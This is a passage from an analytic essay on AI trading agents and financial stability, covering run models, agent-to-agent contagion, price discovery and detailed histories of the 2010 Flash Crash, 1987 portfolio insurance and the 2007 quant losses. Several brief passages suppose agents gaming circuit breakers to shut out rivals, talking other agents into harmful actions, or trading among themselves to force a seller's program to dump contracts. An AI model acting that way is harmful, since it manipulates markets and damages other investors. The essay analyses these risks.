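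He has less faith in emergency measures. Exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp move, and he agrees that these have helped contain flash crashes. But agents that understand the rule can exploit it. They could sell early because a halt is close, trigger a halt to shut out rivals, or take positions for the reopening. A kill switch that turned off all AI trading might do more harm than the trading itself. Firms would be left with half-finished hedges, margin calls would follow, and most of the market's liquidity would vanish, since automated traders supply it. Requiring human approval of large trades has the original problem that people can't usefully approve what they don't understand. Separate venues would at least make a kill switch more credible, since trading could move to the slow venue.

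One difficulty with the proposal is that if the same share trades in both venues, anyone with access to both will buy where it is cheaper and sell where it is more expensive, so a crash in the fast venue will reach the slow one within moments. If regulators block such trades, the share can have different prices in the two venues while the block lasts. People in the slow venue would be safer from the agents' reactions, but they would also miss anything the agents had correctly worked out.

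### Speed and the rush to leave

Agents can also make a market fragile even when people fully understand them. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) models investors who choose whether to stay invested or run. Each has more reason to run when others do. The AI investors have precise information, use shared data and act fast.

Let θ be the strength of the underlying economy, with a crisis when it falls below a threshold θ*. In the model

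θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

where μ is the share of investors that use AI, and c and b are a cost and a benefit that enter each investor's choice. AI investors count in full towards a run, and the slower conventional investors count only at a rate p, which is less than 1. The threshold therefore rises with μ, and economic conditions that the market would once have survived now bring on a crisis.

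If c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.4, the threshold is 0.23 when AI makes up 10% of the market and 0.47 when it makes up 90%. If θ were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of a crisis would roughly double. A complete switch from conventional to AI investors multiplies the threshold by 1/p, so the effect depends heavily on how slowly conventional investors get out. The switch multiplies the threshold by 2.5 when p is 0.4, but raises it by only 11% when p is 0.9 and conventional investors already get out almost as fast as machines.

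Danielsson and Uthemann expect ordinary days to become calmer while the worst days get worse. Well-informed investors who read the same data will usually agree that it is safe to stay in the market, but on a bad day they will all see it as unsafe. A supervisor who watched only day-to-day volatility might conclude that AI had made the market safer. Lower volatility would also encourage any bank with a value-at-risk limit to borrow more.

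They also argue that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in finance, such as debt, liquidity stress and opacity. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) warns against treating a list of new triggers as an analysis of systemic risk, because the triggers all act on a few old vulnerabilities. By that reasoning, agents that trade second-hand bicycles without debt should worry us much less than agents that manage funds, even if both run on the same model.

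### Faults that pass from agent to agent

A fault can also travel without any price to carry it. One agent may pass another a corrupted file or a bad instruction. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat this like an epidemic. (Both work in the US Federal Reserve System and write in a personal capacity.) If each agent has links to c others on average, and a fault passes along a link with probability q, then each faulty agent infects about c × q more. Below 1, outbreaks stay small. Above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a fraction S of all agents, where

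S = 1 − e^(−cqS)

The product cq plays much the same role as κ in a sell-off. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents can also persuade each other. If each faulty agent causes, on average, 0.8 new cases through technical links and talks 0.4 other agents into the same harmful action, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31% of the agents. An engineer who checked only the technical links would have judged this system safe.

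Dividing the agents into four sealed groups would limit an outbreak from a single source to about 8%. An outbreak can exceed that limit if it starts in several groups at once, or if agents can still message agents in other groups.

The most surprising result is that running agents on different models, the usual remedy for monoculture, doesn't prevent common risk if agents copy one another more under stress. Suppose the agents have no common source of error, but each partly copies the average behaviour of the others, with weight λ. Copying multiplies the average harm by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is constant, this makes the average worse but adds no common risk in a large population. If λ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 under stress, however, average harm doubles for the whole population at once, and having more agents or more varied models doesn't help.

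Nagaraj and Lee say it is a conjecture that AI agents defer to each other more under stress. They also describe all their parameter values as illustrative and call calibration the main unsolved problem.

### Permeability

Much of the damage from failures in agent markets would be tolerable if it stayed among the agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* uses "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade with each other, and "permeability" for how much events inside and outside that economy can affect each other. When permeability is high, a crash among agents can become a crisis for households and firms. The danger also depends on the share of economic activity that runs through the agents' markets.

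One way to reduce permeability is to give agents their own currency. They would pay each other in it, and people would oversee its exchange for ordinary money. A sudden collapse in the agent market would then reach the wider economy more slowly. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests only partial insulation, and this arrangement would provide that at best. A firm with a large balance in the agents' currency would still be poorer after a collapse, however carefully people supervised the exchange.

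The permeability of the whole system results from everyone's separate choices, and no single firm or government sets it. A firm that kept its agents behind a barrier might lose business to one that didn't. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore expects a large, highly permeable agent economy to emerge unplanned unless people coordinate.

Sealing the boundary between the agent and human economies would block trade and also information about what people want and what things are worth, because that information enters through the same channels that let trouble out. An agent economy that people rarely touched would be safer for them, but it would have less to keep its prices close to fundamental value.

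### Whether agents discover anything

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that prices would improve. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. Finding sellers, comparing offers and haggling take time, so people settle for something adequate. An agent can do these things at very low cost. It can start negotiating for a holiday rental eighteen months ahead and run many negotiations at once. It should be less susceptible to uninformative advertising and to contracts, including many phone contracts, that profit from customers who misjudge their own use. Firms would then earn more by making what people want, and sales would give them clearer evidence of what that is.

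On this view, agents shrink the average mistake in the coffee example, because human shoppers also have biases and share many of them. This seems to me the most important point in the agents' favour. Tracking error under agents has to be compared with tracking error under real people, not under the ideal consumers of textbooks.

Shahidi and colleagues qualify this by noting that economists once expected the Internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, and it largely didn't. Easier search can even raise prices where products differ, and firms may find new ways to hide their true prices from agents. Signals also become less informative when they take little effort to send. When anyone can send out hundreds of tailored job applications, an application is no longer strong evidence of interest in the job, and employers find it harder to choose.

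*When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies*, an opinion piece published by Mises Wire in April 2026, argues that the prices AI agents agree on with each other reveal nothing new. It draws on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people. According to the article, agents only carry out objectives set beforehand, so when a buyer's agent with a budget and a seller's agent with a minimum margin reach a price, it was already implicit in their instructions.

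That conclusion is too strong. Suppose three buyers' agents have limits of £30, £50 and £70, and three sellers' agents have minimums of £20, £40 and £60. Two sales can take place at a single price between £40 and £50. The six instructions do determine this range, but nobody knew all six, so everyone learns something from the price. Hayek had this kind of scattered knowledge in mind. The article's comparison of agent markets to central planning also fails, because agents that spend their own principals' money still bid against each other for scarce resources. Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) argues that AI planners can't replace markets because prices arise from this kind of competitive bidding.

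The Hayekian case is stronger for wants that people discover while they shop. Someone who sets out to buy a cheap desk may see a solid one, sit at it and decide it's worth twice as much. An agent acting on instructions from that morning won't discover this preference. In Anthropic's classifieds market, each agent knew its principal from an interview of under ten minutes. Even according to Knowledge Problem, an economics site that is more hopeful about agents, the hard part will be stating and learning preferences rather than carrying out the trades.

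The difficulty is worst for complicated purchases, where agents could also help most. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* points out that a price is enough to sell oranges, since the seller doesn't care what the buyer does with them. Jobs and homes involve many more considerations, and an agent could weigh thousands of options. But Hadfield and Koh report a model by Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins search for matches on people's behalf. In the model, when enough characteristics matter, small errors in how the stand-ins represent people add up, and a person does better by meeting two candidates than by having a stand-in search an unlimited number.

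Mises Wire cites digital advertising as evidence, where programs have bought and sold for over a decade and fraud takes 20% to 30% of spending. This supports a narrower claim, that sellers will cheat a buying program if they know its criteria and the criteria are slow to change. But fraud is deliberate, and we can't say how much of it automation caused without a comparable market run by people.

A little algebra helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose each agent's bid puts weight w on what its principal thinks the good is worth and the rest on the last market price. If principals value it at V on average, then

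price now = w × V + (1 − w) × last price

and any gap between price and value shrinks by a factor of 1 − w each round. At w = 0.5, a £10 gap falls below £1 in four rounds. At 0.05 it takes 45. At zero the gap never closes, because every agent is asking the others what the good is worth. An instruction to "pay a fair price" might produce something close to this if the agent judges fairness by recent sales.

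Agents that trade every second would complete 45 rounds in under a minute, so even a small w may be enough if V is up to date. The optimists expect agents to learn people's wants more fully, which would raise w and make V more accurate, while the Hayekians expect people to stop forming their own valuations once they no longer shop. Neither side estimates w for agents or for the people they would replace.

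## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 US share prices fell by several per cent within a few minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Computer programs did much of the trading. They followed fixed rules, so they weren't AI agents in the present sense, but few other episodes show in such detail how automated traders react to one another. The main futures exchange recorded every trade and the account on each side of it.

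Most of what we know about the futures market that day comes from two sources. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) later analysed the trading records in more depth. The two accounts are not fully independent, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators based part of their report on an early version of the paper.

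### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that afternoon. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole share market or to insure against a fall in it, and E-mini prices tend to reflect changes in the market's value before share prices do. E-minis trade only on an electronic platform run by the exchange company CME, where nobody is obliged to keep offering to buy or sell.

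Markets were already nervous because of Greece's government debt. According to the regulators, buy orders waiting in the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. New York time. At 2:32 a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Its automated program, which the regulators call the Sell Algorithm, was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long that took.

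At first, fast trading firms, arbitrageurs and investors who wanted to hold the contracts bought enough to meet the selling. The arbitrageurs also sold the equivalent shares or index funds, which passed the selling on to the share market. Then buyers became scarce, and between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-mini lost more than 5%. By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to climb.

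Individual shares and exchange-traded funds (funds whose shares trade on an exchange) then had their own liquidity crisis. Many firms' systems had paused automatically, and some market makers had widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or left the market. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which turn into sales once a price drops to a chosen level. As the market fell, these orders reached exchanges with hardly any buyers. A market maker that had to show a price but didn't want to trade could post a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. Once the orders at reasonable prices ran out, some trades took place at stub-quote prices.

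Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its pre-drop level, and most shares had recovered too. At its worst, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had been down about 9% on the day, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). The E-mini finished the session about 3% down.

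The exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash. The cancellations affected 326 securities, up from the SEC chair's initial count of 286. For a share that had traded at $40, the exchanges would cancel a sale at $16 but not one at $17, so some sellers were left with losses of more than half on shares that recovered within minutes. Many of the cancelled trades were in exchange-traded funds, whose managers said nothing had gone seriously wrong inside the funds. The regulators noted that uncertainty about which trades will stand can make firms reluctant to buy during a crash.

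### A sale that sped up with other people's trading

In the three days before the crash, traders exchanged an average of 2.4 million E-minis during the 405 minutes that Kirilenko and colleagues studied each day, or about 5,900 a minute. At 9% of that pace, the fund's program would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to finish, but it took about 20 minutes. The same fund had once spent more than five hours selling its first 75,000 contracts, using both manual trading and programs that took price and time into account.

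Trading volume includes every resale. If a fast trader buys a contract from the fund's selling program and sells it to another fast trader, who sells it to a third, all three trades raise the program's target, even though the fund has sold only one contract.

A little algebra shows how strong this feedback can be. Let B be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for unrelated reasons. Let k be the number of trades that follow from each contract the program sells, including the first. Then

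sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + k × sales this minute)

The loop gain is 0.09k. With B at 10,000, the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute if nobody resells (k = 1), about 1,640 if k is 5, and about 4,740 if k is 9. If k is above about 11, the gain exceeds 1 and sales keep accelerating until the program has nothing left to sell or somebody stops it. These values of k are illustrative, but the fund did sell about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or about 2,700 a minute.

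The fund's program would have sold faster even if the price had stayed level, as long as other traders kept trading contracts with one another. Unlike the sellers in a liquidity spiral, the fund wasn't responding to losses or margin calls.

### Sorting 15,000 accounts

Kirilenko and colleagues used audit-trail data, which record each trade's buyer, seller, price, size and time to the second, and which side initiated it. The data don't include the type of business behind each account, so the researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded.

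The first step was to identify intermediaries, traders who buy from people in a hurry to sell, then resell soon afterwards. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5% of its daily volume, and its minute-by-minute position could differ from that end-of-day level by only about 0.5% of volume. The High Frequency Traders are the 16 most active intermediaries, and the Market Makers are the rest. These two labels are based on trading before the crash, so an account couldn't gain or lose one through its behaviour during the crash. The other classes depend on each day's trading.

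| Class | How an account qualified | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 most active intermediaries | 16 | 34% | 29% |
| Market Makers | All other intermediaries | 179 | 10% | 9% |
| Fundamental Buyers | Ended the day with net purchases of at least 15% of own volume | 1,263 | 12% | 12% |
| Fundamental Sellers | Ended the day with net sales of at least 15% of own volume | 1,276 | 12% | 10% |
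| Opportunistic Traders | Everyone else trading ten contracts or more | 5,808 | 31% | 40% |
| Small Traders | Traded fewer than ten contracts | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The intermediaries could absorb little of a sale this size. High-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and market makers never more than 1,500. While prices were falling, Fundamental Sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference, probably because many of them were selling shares at the same time, which reduced their risk.

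This fits Huang and Wang's model of crashes without a market-wide shock. In Pierre-Olivier Weill's model, intermediaries stay out during the drop and buy as prices recover. During the Flash Crash, however, both the high-frequency traders and the market makers bought as prices fell. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and the price dropped further as they sold. The market makers kept theirs until after the pause.

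### What the fast traders did

To test whether any group's behaviour changed, Kirilenko and colleagues related each group's purchases, second by second, to price changes in that second and the twenty before it. They measured prices in ticks, the smallest possible move, worth $12.50 a contract. In ordinary trading, the high-frequency traders bought about 31 contracts net in a second when the price rose by a tick, and sold about as many when it fell by one. Market makers did the opposite, buying about 15 when the price fell by a tick.

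During the fall, the high-frequency traders' figure was about 33, which is not statistically different from before, but the market makers' behaviour changed. They bought only about one contract for each tick down and sold about 11 in the following second. They did more of their buying several seconds later, so their overall response changed little, but until then the market had lost some of its negative feedback.

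The result for the high-frequency traders is well known and often overstated. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and the margin of error is wide enough that the study could have missed a 40% change in their same-second response. The equations also explain less than 4% of the variation in what either group bought and sold. After the pause, the high-frequency traders began to sell about nine contracts for each tick the price rose, though a joint test of all the coefficients found no significant shift. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, cite the study as showing that intermediaries did not change their behaviour as prices fell, but that holds only for the 16 fastest accounts, not for the market makers.

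Fast traders buy as the price rises and sell as it falls partly because they can anticipate a move. Suppose 100 buy orders are left at the current price and sellers keep arriving. A fast trader sells to the last of those buyers before they can cancel, and the price steps down. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made 55% of the sales to waiting buyers in the last 100 contracts before such a step, and 15% in the first 100 after it. On 6 May the figures were 39% and 15%. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this to theories of quote sniping, in which faster traders profit from slower traders' outdated prices. They don't claim that this trading caused the crash, since prices and positions affect each other.

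### Hot-potato trading

By 2:45 p.m., high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts around. The regulators reported that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators called this a hot-potato effect because each firm that received a contract tried to pass it on within moments.

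All this trading made the market look busier than it was. High volume usually means that plenty of people are willing to trade, and the fund's program used volume as its only guide to how much the market could absorb. In those 14 seconds, volume was almost no guide to how many contracts anyone wanted to own. This was a brief decoupling of a quantity instead of a price. Something similar could happen in a market for used goods if agents bought items to resell to other agents, and a seller's agent took the number of sales as evidence of demand.

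In a December 2010 draft of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues reported the same pattern over the whole of 6 May: the 16 accounts traded more than 1,455,000 contracts but rarely held more than about 3,000.

The Flash Crash is the closest thing on record to a market in which machines trade mainly with machines, but the match is inexact. Every trade has two sides. If high-frequency traders made up 49% of those sides, they could have been on both sides of at most 49% of trades. If they were matched with counterparties at random, the figure would be about 24%. Other accounts, including many arbitrageurs, also used programs, so the automated share was certainly higher, but the data don't identify those accounts.

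Final investors kept trading over the day as a whole. Total volume on 6 May was more than double the recent average, and Fundamental Buyers' share of it stayed at 12%, so they traded about twice as much as usual. Volume stopped reflecting investors' demand only for a few seconds or minutes, when the price was falling fastest.

### Why it happened

The regulators' report said the fund's sale started the chain of events. The timing fits, and the sale was the largest change in any trader's E-mini position that year. But the fund had sold as much before without a crash, and its 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5% of the day's volume. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported soon afterwards that some people in the markets were unconvinced. The 1.5% figure is weak evidence against the report, though, because so much of the volume was resale. Intermediaries were willing to hold at most 6,000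 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund sold.

People also disagree about how the program sold. Nanex, a market-data firm, argued that it only offered contracts for others to buy and never placed orders that would trade immediately. If so, it did less to drive the price down directly. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, examines the fund's trades and reports that about half its sell orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best price available. This is strong evidence against Nanex's account.

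A second explanation is that buyers withdrew. This best explains the one-cent trades, since a share can't sell for a cent while anybody is offering to buy at a sensible price. It explains the futures market less well, because high-frequency traders there kept trading throughout but became unwilling to hold more contracts. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in a May draft that these traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made the volatility worse. The version published in 2017 doesn't make that causal claim. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, still credits the 2017 version with showing that they amplified the crash, which is closer to the draft's wording.

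Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on broken links between markets. The E-mini and SPY, the main S&P 500 fund, track the same index, so when one becomes cheaper, arbitrageurs buy it and sell the other. This lets a seller in the E-mini draw on buyers in both markets. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link may have failed during the crash and the recovery, leaving the futures market to absorb the selling alone. That would help explain how a sale that the two markets could have absorbed together became too large for one. Fragmentation seems to have mattered in individual funds too. Ananth Madhavan found that the funds whose prices reached stub quotes were ones whose trading was spread over many venues.

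The remaining possible cause is spoofing, which means placing orders and planning to cancel them before anyone accepts them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based E-mini trader, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. On the day of the crash, his program had kept large sell orders a little above the market price for hours. Other traders may have read these as a sign of heavy selling to come and become less willing to buy. But by the authorities' own account, he turned the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues' data can't settle whether spoofing contributed, because they cover only orders that led to trades and so exclude successful spoof orders.

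These accounts mostly concern different parts of the afternoon, so several can be true at once. Nervous traders, and perhaps Sarao, left few buy orders in the E-mini. The fund's sale took up all that intermediaries were willing to hold, and resales among fast traders then made its program sell faster. The sharpest disagreement is over whether arbitrage failed before the price collapsed or as a result of the collapse, which affects how much of the fall to call endogenous. A separate statistical claim is that one measure of order flow signalled danger hours beforehand, but even if correct, this explains little about the cause.

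### The five-second pause

The exchange's safeguard, called Stop Logic, is meant to prevent cascades of stop orders. These orders sell when the price falls, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. Before executing such a chain, the software checks how far it would move the price. If the move would exceed a limit, which for the E-mini was six index points (less than 0.6%), trading pauses for five seconds. Traders can place, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no orders are executed. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction like the one that opens the trading day.

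The pause lasted five seconds, which is long for a program though very short for a person, and it interrupted the resales. The auction then brought buyers who had arrived during the pause together with all the waiting sellers at once. The E-mini began to rise almost immediately. This recovery alone doesn't prove that the pause caused it, because the price may have been close to its floor anyway. Shares offer a rough comparison, because they had no similar pause across all their venues and the market-wide halt then in force required a fall of at least 10%. Some shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

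US exchanges soon introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved 10% within five minutes, and later replaced them with moving price bands. Regulators also banned stub quotes. Pausing individual shares can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the new rules triggered nearly 1,300 halts, and traders found it hard to price funds whose underlying shares weren't trading.

A common objection to halts is the magnet effect. When traders see a halt approaching, those who need to sell that day may rush to sell first, and their selling triggers the halt. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Suppose trading stops when an index is down 7%, and it is now down 6%. A fund that had planned to sell over the next two hours can sell everything now or wait and risk being unable to sell at all. If many funds sell now, the loop gain rises as the price nears the limit.

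Evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. In Taiwan, where a share couldn't trade beyond its limit until the next day, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated as they approached the upper limit, with weaker evidence of acceleration near the lower one. In Spain, where reaching a limit led only to a short auction, Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect. This difference makes sense if traders rush because they fear being locked out for a long time, in which case a five-second pause would give them almost no reason to rush.

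In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index was down 5% and closed the market for the day when it was down 7%. On 4 and 7 January, the index hit the first limit, then hit the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Traders were also reacting to bad economic news, so not all of the selling was an attempt to get out before trading stopped. US markets have a wider gap between limits, with the first halt at 7% and the second at 13%. They halted four times in March 2020 and never reached the second limit.

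Brunnermeier's worry about agents that exploit circuit breakers is partly about a stronger magnet effect. An agent that can estimate the chance of a halt more precisely than a person will know better when to exit before one. A Stop Logic halt is harder to predict than one triggered at a fixed percentage, because it depends on how many buy and stop orders are waiting, and outsiders can see only some of these. A capable agent might still learn to estimate the chance of one.

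### Fixed rules and learning agents

The crash shows that automated traders can destabilise a market even when each does what its owner intended. The fund's program sold at the pace it was set to, and the high-frequency traders kept their positions small, as they did every day. Aldridge and Krawciw draw the same lesson for firms that test AI agents one at a time. A test of the fund's program on its own would have shown it working correctly, because the danger came from other traders' reactions to its sales. The crash did not require the traders to share a model or a data source.

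It is much harder to say how learning agents would have behaved in their place. An agent that had learned from past crashes might have noticed that the volume was mostly resale and slowed its selling. A trading agent with spare cash could have recognised a seller who didn't care about price and bought from it, as Colliard's high-frequency traders do. But learning could also have made things worse. Agents that worked out that a seller was following volume could have traded among themselves to make it sell faster, then bought at the bottom. Agents that had learned from 2010 to leave the market early might all have left at 2:33.

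We can't estimate from one crash how likely any of these outcomes is. Even if the programs' rules were fixed, we couldn't estimate how often they would crash a market on other days, or what share of automated trading makes a crash likely. Aldridge and Krawciw also point out that an agent that keeps retraining may behave differently six months after its owner tested it, so even a complete record of one day would go out of date.

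The recovery may be the part of the crash that applies least to markets of AI agents. S&P 500 futures track the shares of 500 large companies, and many investors had both a view of what those companies were worth and the money to act on it, so once selling paused, they knew roughly what price to bid. In a market for freelance work or second-hand goods, where each item is different and agents base their valuations on recent sales, the agents would still be relying on the same wrong prices after a five-second pause.

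## Other episodes in which automated rules reacted to each other

The Flash Crash involved thousands of accounts following many different rules, so it is hard to tell which reactions mattered most. The simplest recorded case of rules reacting to each other involved two sellers of the same book.

### A textbook for $23.7 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

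Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he kept reloading the page until he had worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, $100 becomes $23.7 million in about 52 rounds, or seven and a half weeks. Eisen didn't see where the prices started, but his later figures fit the rules closely. Soon after he began watching, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds would bring that price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak he recorded on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*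 (2011), profnath had noticed the inflated prices.

Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to sell it for slightly less than any other new copy. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that other firms' software let Amazon sellers do this, for example by always staying $1 below their rivals. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since it always set a higher price than the competition. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book. It had far more good ratings than most sellers, so a cautious customer might pay extra, and bordeebook would then have to buy a copy elsewhere at a price that left it a profit.

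The price lost all connection with the book's value without a single sale, because the only input to each rule was the other seller's price. Suppose the sellers had also given some weight, w, to an outside estimate of value, V:

price after a round = (1 − w) × 1.268 × last price + w × V

The growth stops only if (1 − w) × 1.268 is below 1, which requires w above about 0.21. With w at 0.5 and V at $100, the price would settle at about $137. With w at 0.1, the price would still have kept growing without limit, only more slowly. A fixed ceiling would have been simpler, and Eisen notes that neither program had such a "sanity check".

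### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

US share prices fell 31% between the close on Tuesday 13 October 1987 and the close on Monday 19 October. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan asked to explain the fall, put much of the blame on portfolio insurance, the selling rule that Gennotte and Leland later modelled. Managers were running $60–90 billion of shares under such rules, over four times as much as at the start of the year. After a 10% fall in the market, a typical rule required managers to sell more than 20% of the portfolio. Most insurers sold index futures instead of shares, and arbitrageurs passed the selling pressure on to the stock market, as they did again in 2010.

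The selling began in response to news on Wednesday the 14th, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected and members of a congressional committee proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. Under their formulas, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one insurer's model generated an instruction for a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

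Other traders understood the formulas and could see that the insurers had fallen behind. Some of them sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply after the insurers had finished. Critics of sunshine trading fear that announcing orders in advance invites this kind of trading, but nobody had announced the insurers' sales.

On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. The insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, more than 40% of that day's futures trading, excluding trades by market makers. One institution also sold 13 batches of shares worth almost $100 million each. But the Task Force found that the insurers sold only a small fraction of the amount their formulas prescribed. People still handled the trading, and *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) explains that insurers ran their models periodically and then traded in batches. Software that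 carried out every instruction immediately would have tried to sell far more.

#### Two prices for the same shares

On Monday afternoon the stock exchange's electronic order system became too slow for arbitrageurs to rely on, and on Tuesday the exchange stopped brokers from using it for arbitrage on their own account. Futures prices and share prices then diverged. At Tuesday's low, the futures price implied a Dow of about 1,400, but the Dow itself was just above 1,700. We can measure this gap of about 18% without knowing what the shares were really worth, and it means that at least one of the two prices was wrong.

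Part of the crash was temporary. The Dow fell 11.2% in the last hour of Monday's trading, opened 12.1% higher on Tuesday and had lost 11.4% again by noon. The value of American companies is unlikely to have changed so much, so quickly and in both directions. But in the following days the Dow settled between 1,900 and 2,000, well below the 2,500 at which it had begun the previous Wednesday. Most of the fall lasted, so the crash may have corrected prices that had been too high. The Task Force thought that share prices that August had been hard to justify, and that portfolio insurance had helped to raise them. Pension funds had bought more shares because they expected the formulas to get them out in time.

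#### How the selling stopped

Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash. Prices jumped at the opening, then fell again. At 12:15 the main futures exchange stopped trading, which shut out most of the insurers, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt of nearly an hour stopped the selling only while it lasted, unlike the five-second pause in 2010. The fund in 2010 had a fixed number of contracts to sell and was nearly half done, whereas the formulas in 1987 still required billions of dollars of sales.

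The market began its lasting recovery at about 2 p.m., as large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. The planned buybacks totaled more than $6 billion by the evening. These companies resembled the patient, informed buyers in the theoretical models, since they had money and knew their own businesses. Banks also had to keep lending so that securities firms could meet margin calls, which were about ten times their usual size on the futures exchange. Carlson quotes a newspaper report that Citicorp's lending to securities firms rose to $1.4 billion, from a normal level of $200–400 million, after a call from the president of the New York Federal Reserve.

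#### How much the formulas mattered

Regulators and the futures exchange never agreed on how much harm portfolio insurance did. According to Carlson, the SEC thought it had harmed the market, partly because other investors couldn't tell how much more selling was coming, so they held back from buying. The futures exchange called it one source of selling among many. The acting chairman of the CFTC said the trading records didn't match the theory that insurers and arbitrageurs had driven prices down in a spiral.

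The loop gain helps explain their disagreement. A 10% fall in prices obliged the insurers to sell $12–18 billion of shares, only about 0.3–0.5% of the value of all US shares. The gain reaches 1 if sales of that size lower prices by another 10%. Ordinary estimates of price impact imply a much smaller fall, but Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that such estimates are too low for large crashes. A gain well below 1 could still have made the fall considerably worse, especially when other traders sold in anticipation.

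A week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal had reported concerns that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses, although the main share index rose on two of their three worst days. Press reports put their losses since the start of the month at between 5% and 30%. The funds used statistical models to pick shares to buy and shares to sell short (borrow and sell, hoping to buy them back for less). They held about equal amounts of each, so a general rise or fall in the market should have affected them little.

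Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, could not see what the funds owned, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day it buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best. With N shares to choose from, the position in each is

−(1/N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

| | Without extra borrowing | With leverage of 8 to 1 |
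|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A leveraged fund that kept its positions all week would have lost between 2% and 6%, depending on how it rebalanced. One that sold everything on Thursday evening would have lost about a quarter of its money in three days and missed the recovery. Many funds reduced their positions before Friday, some because their lenders or their own risk limits forced them to.

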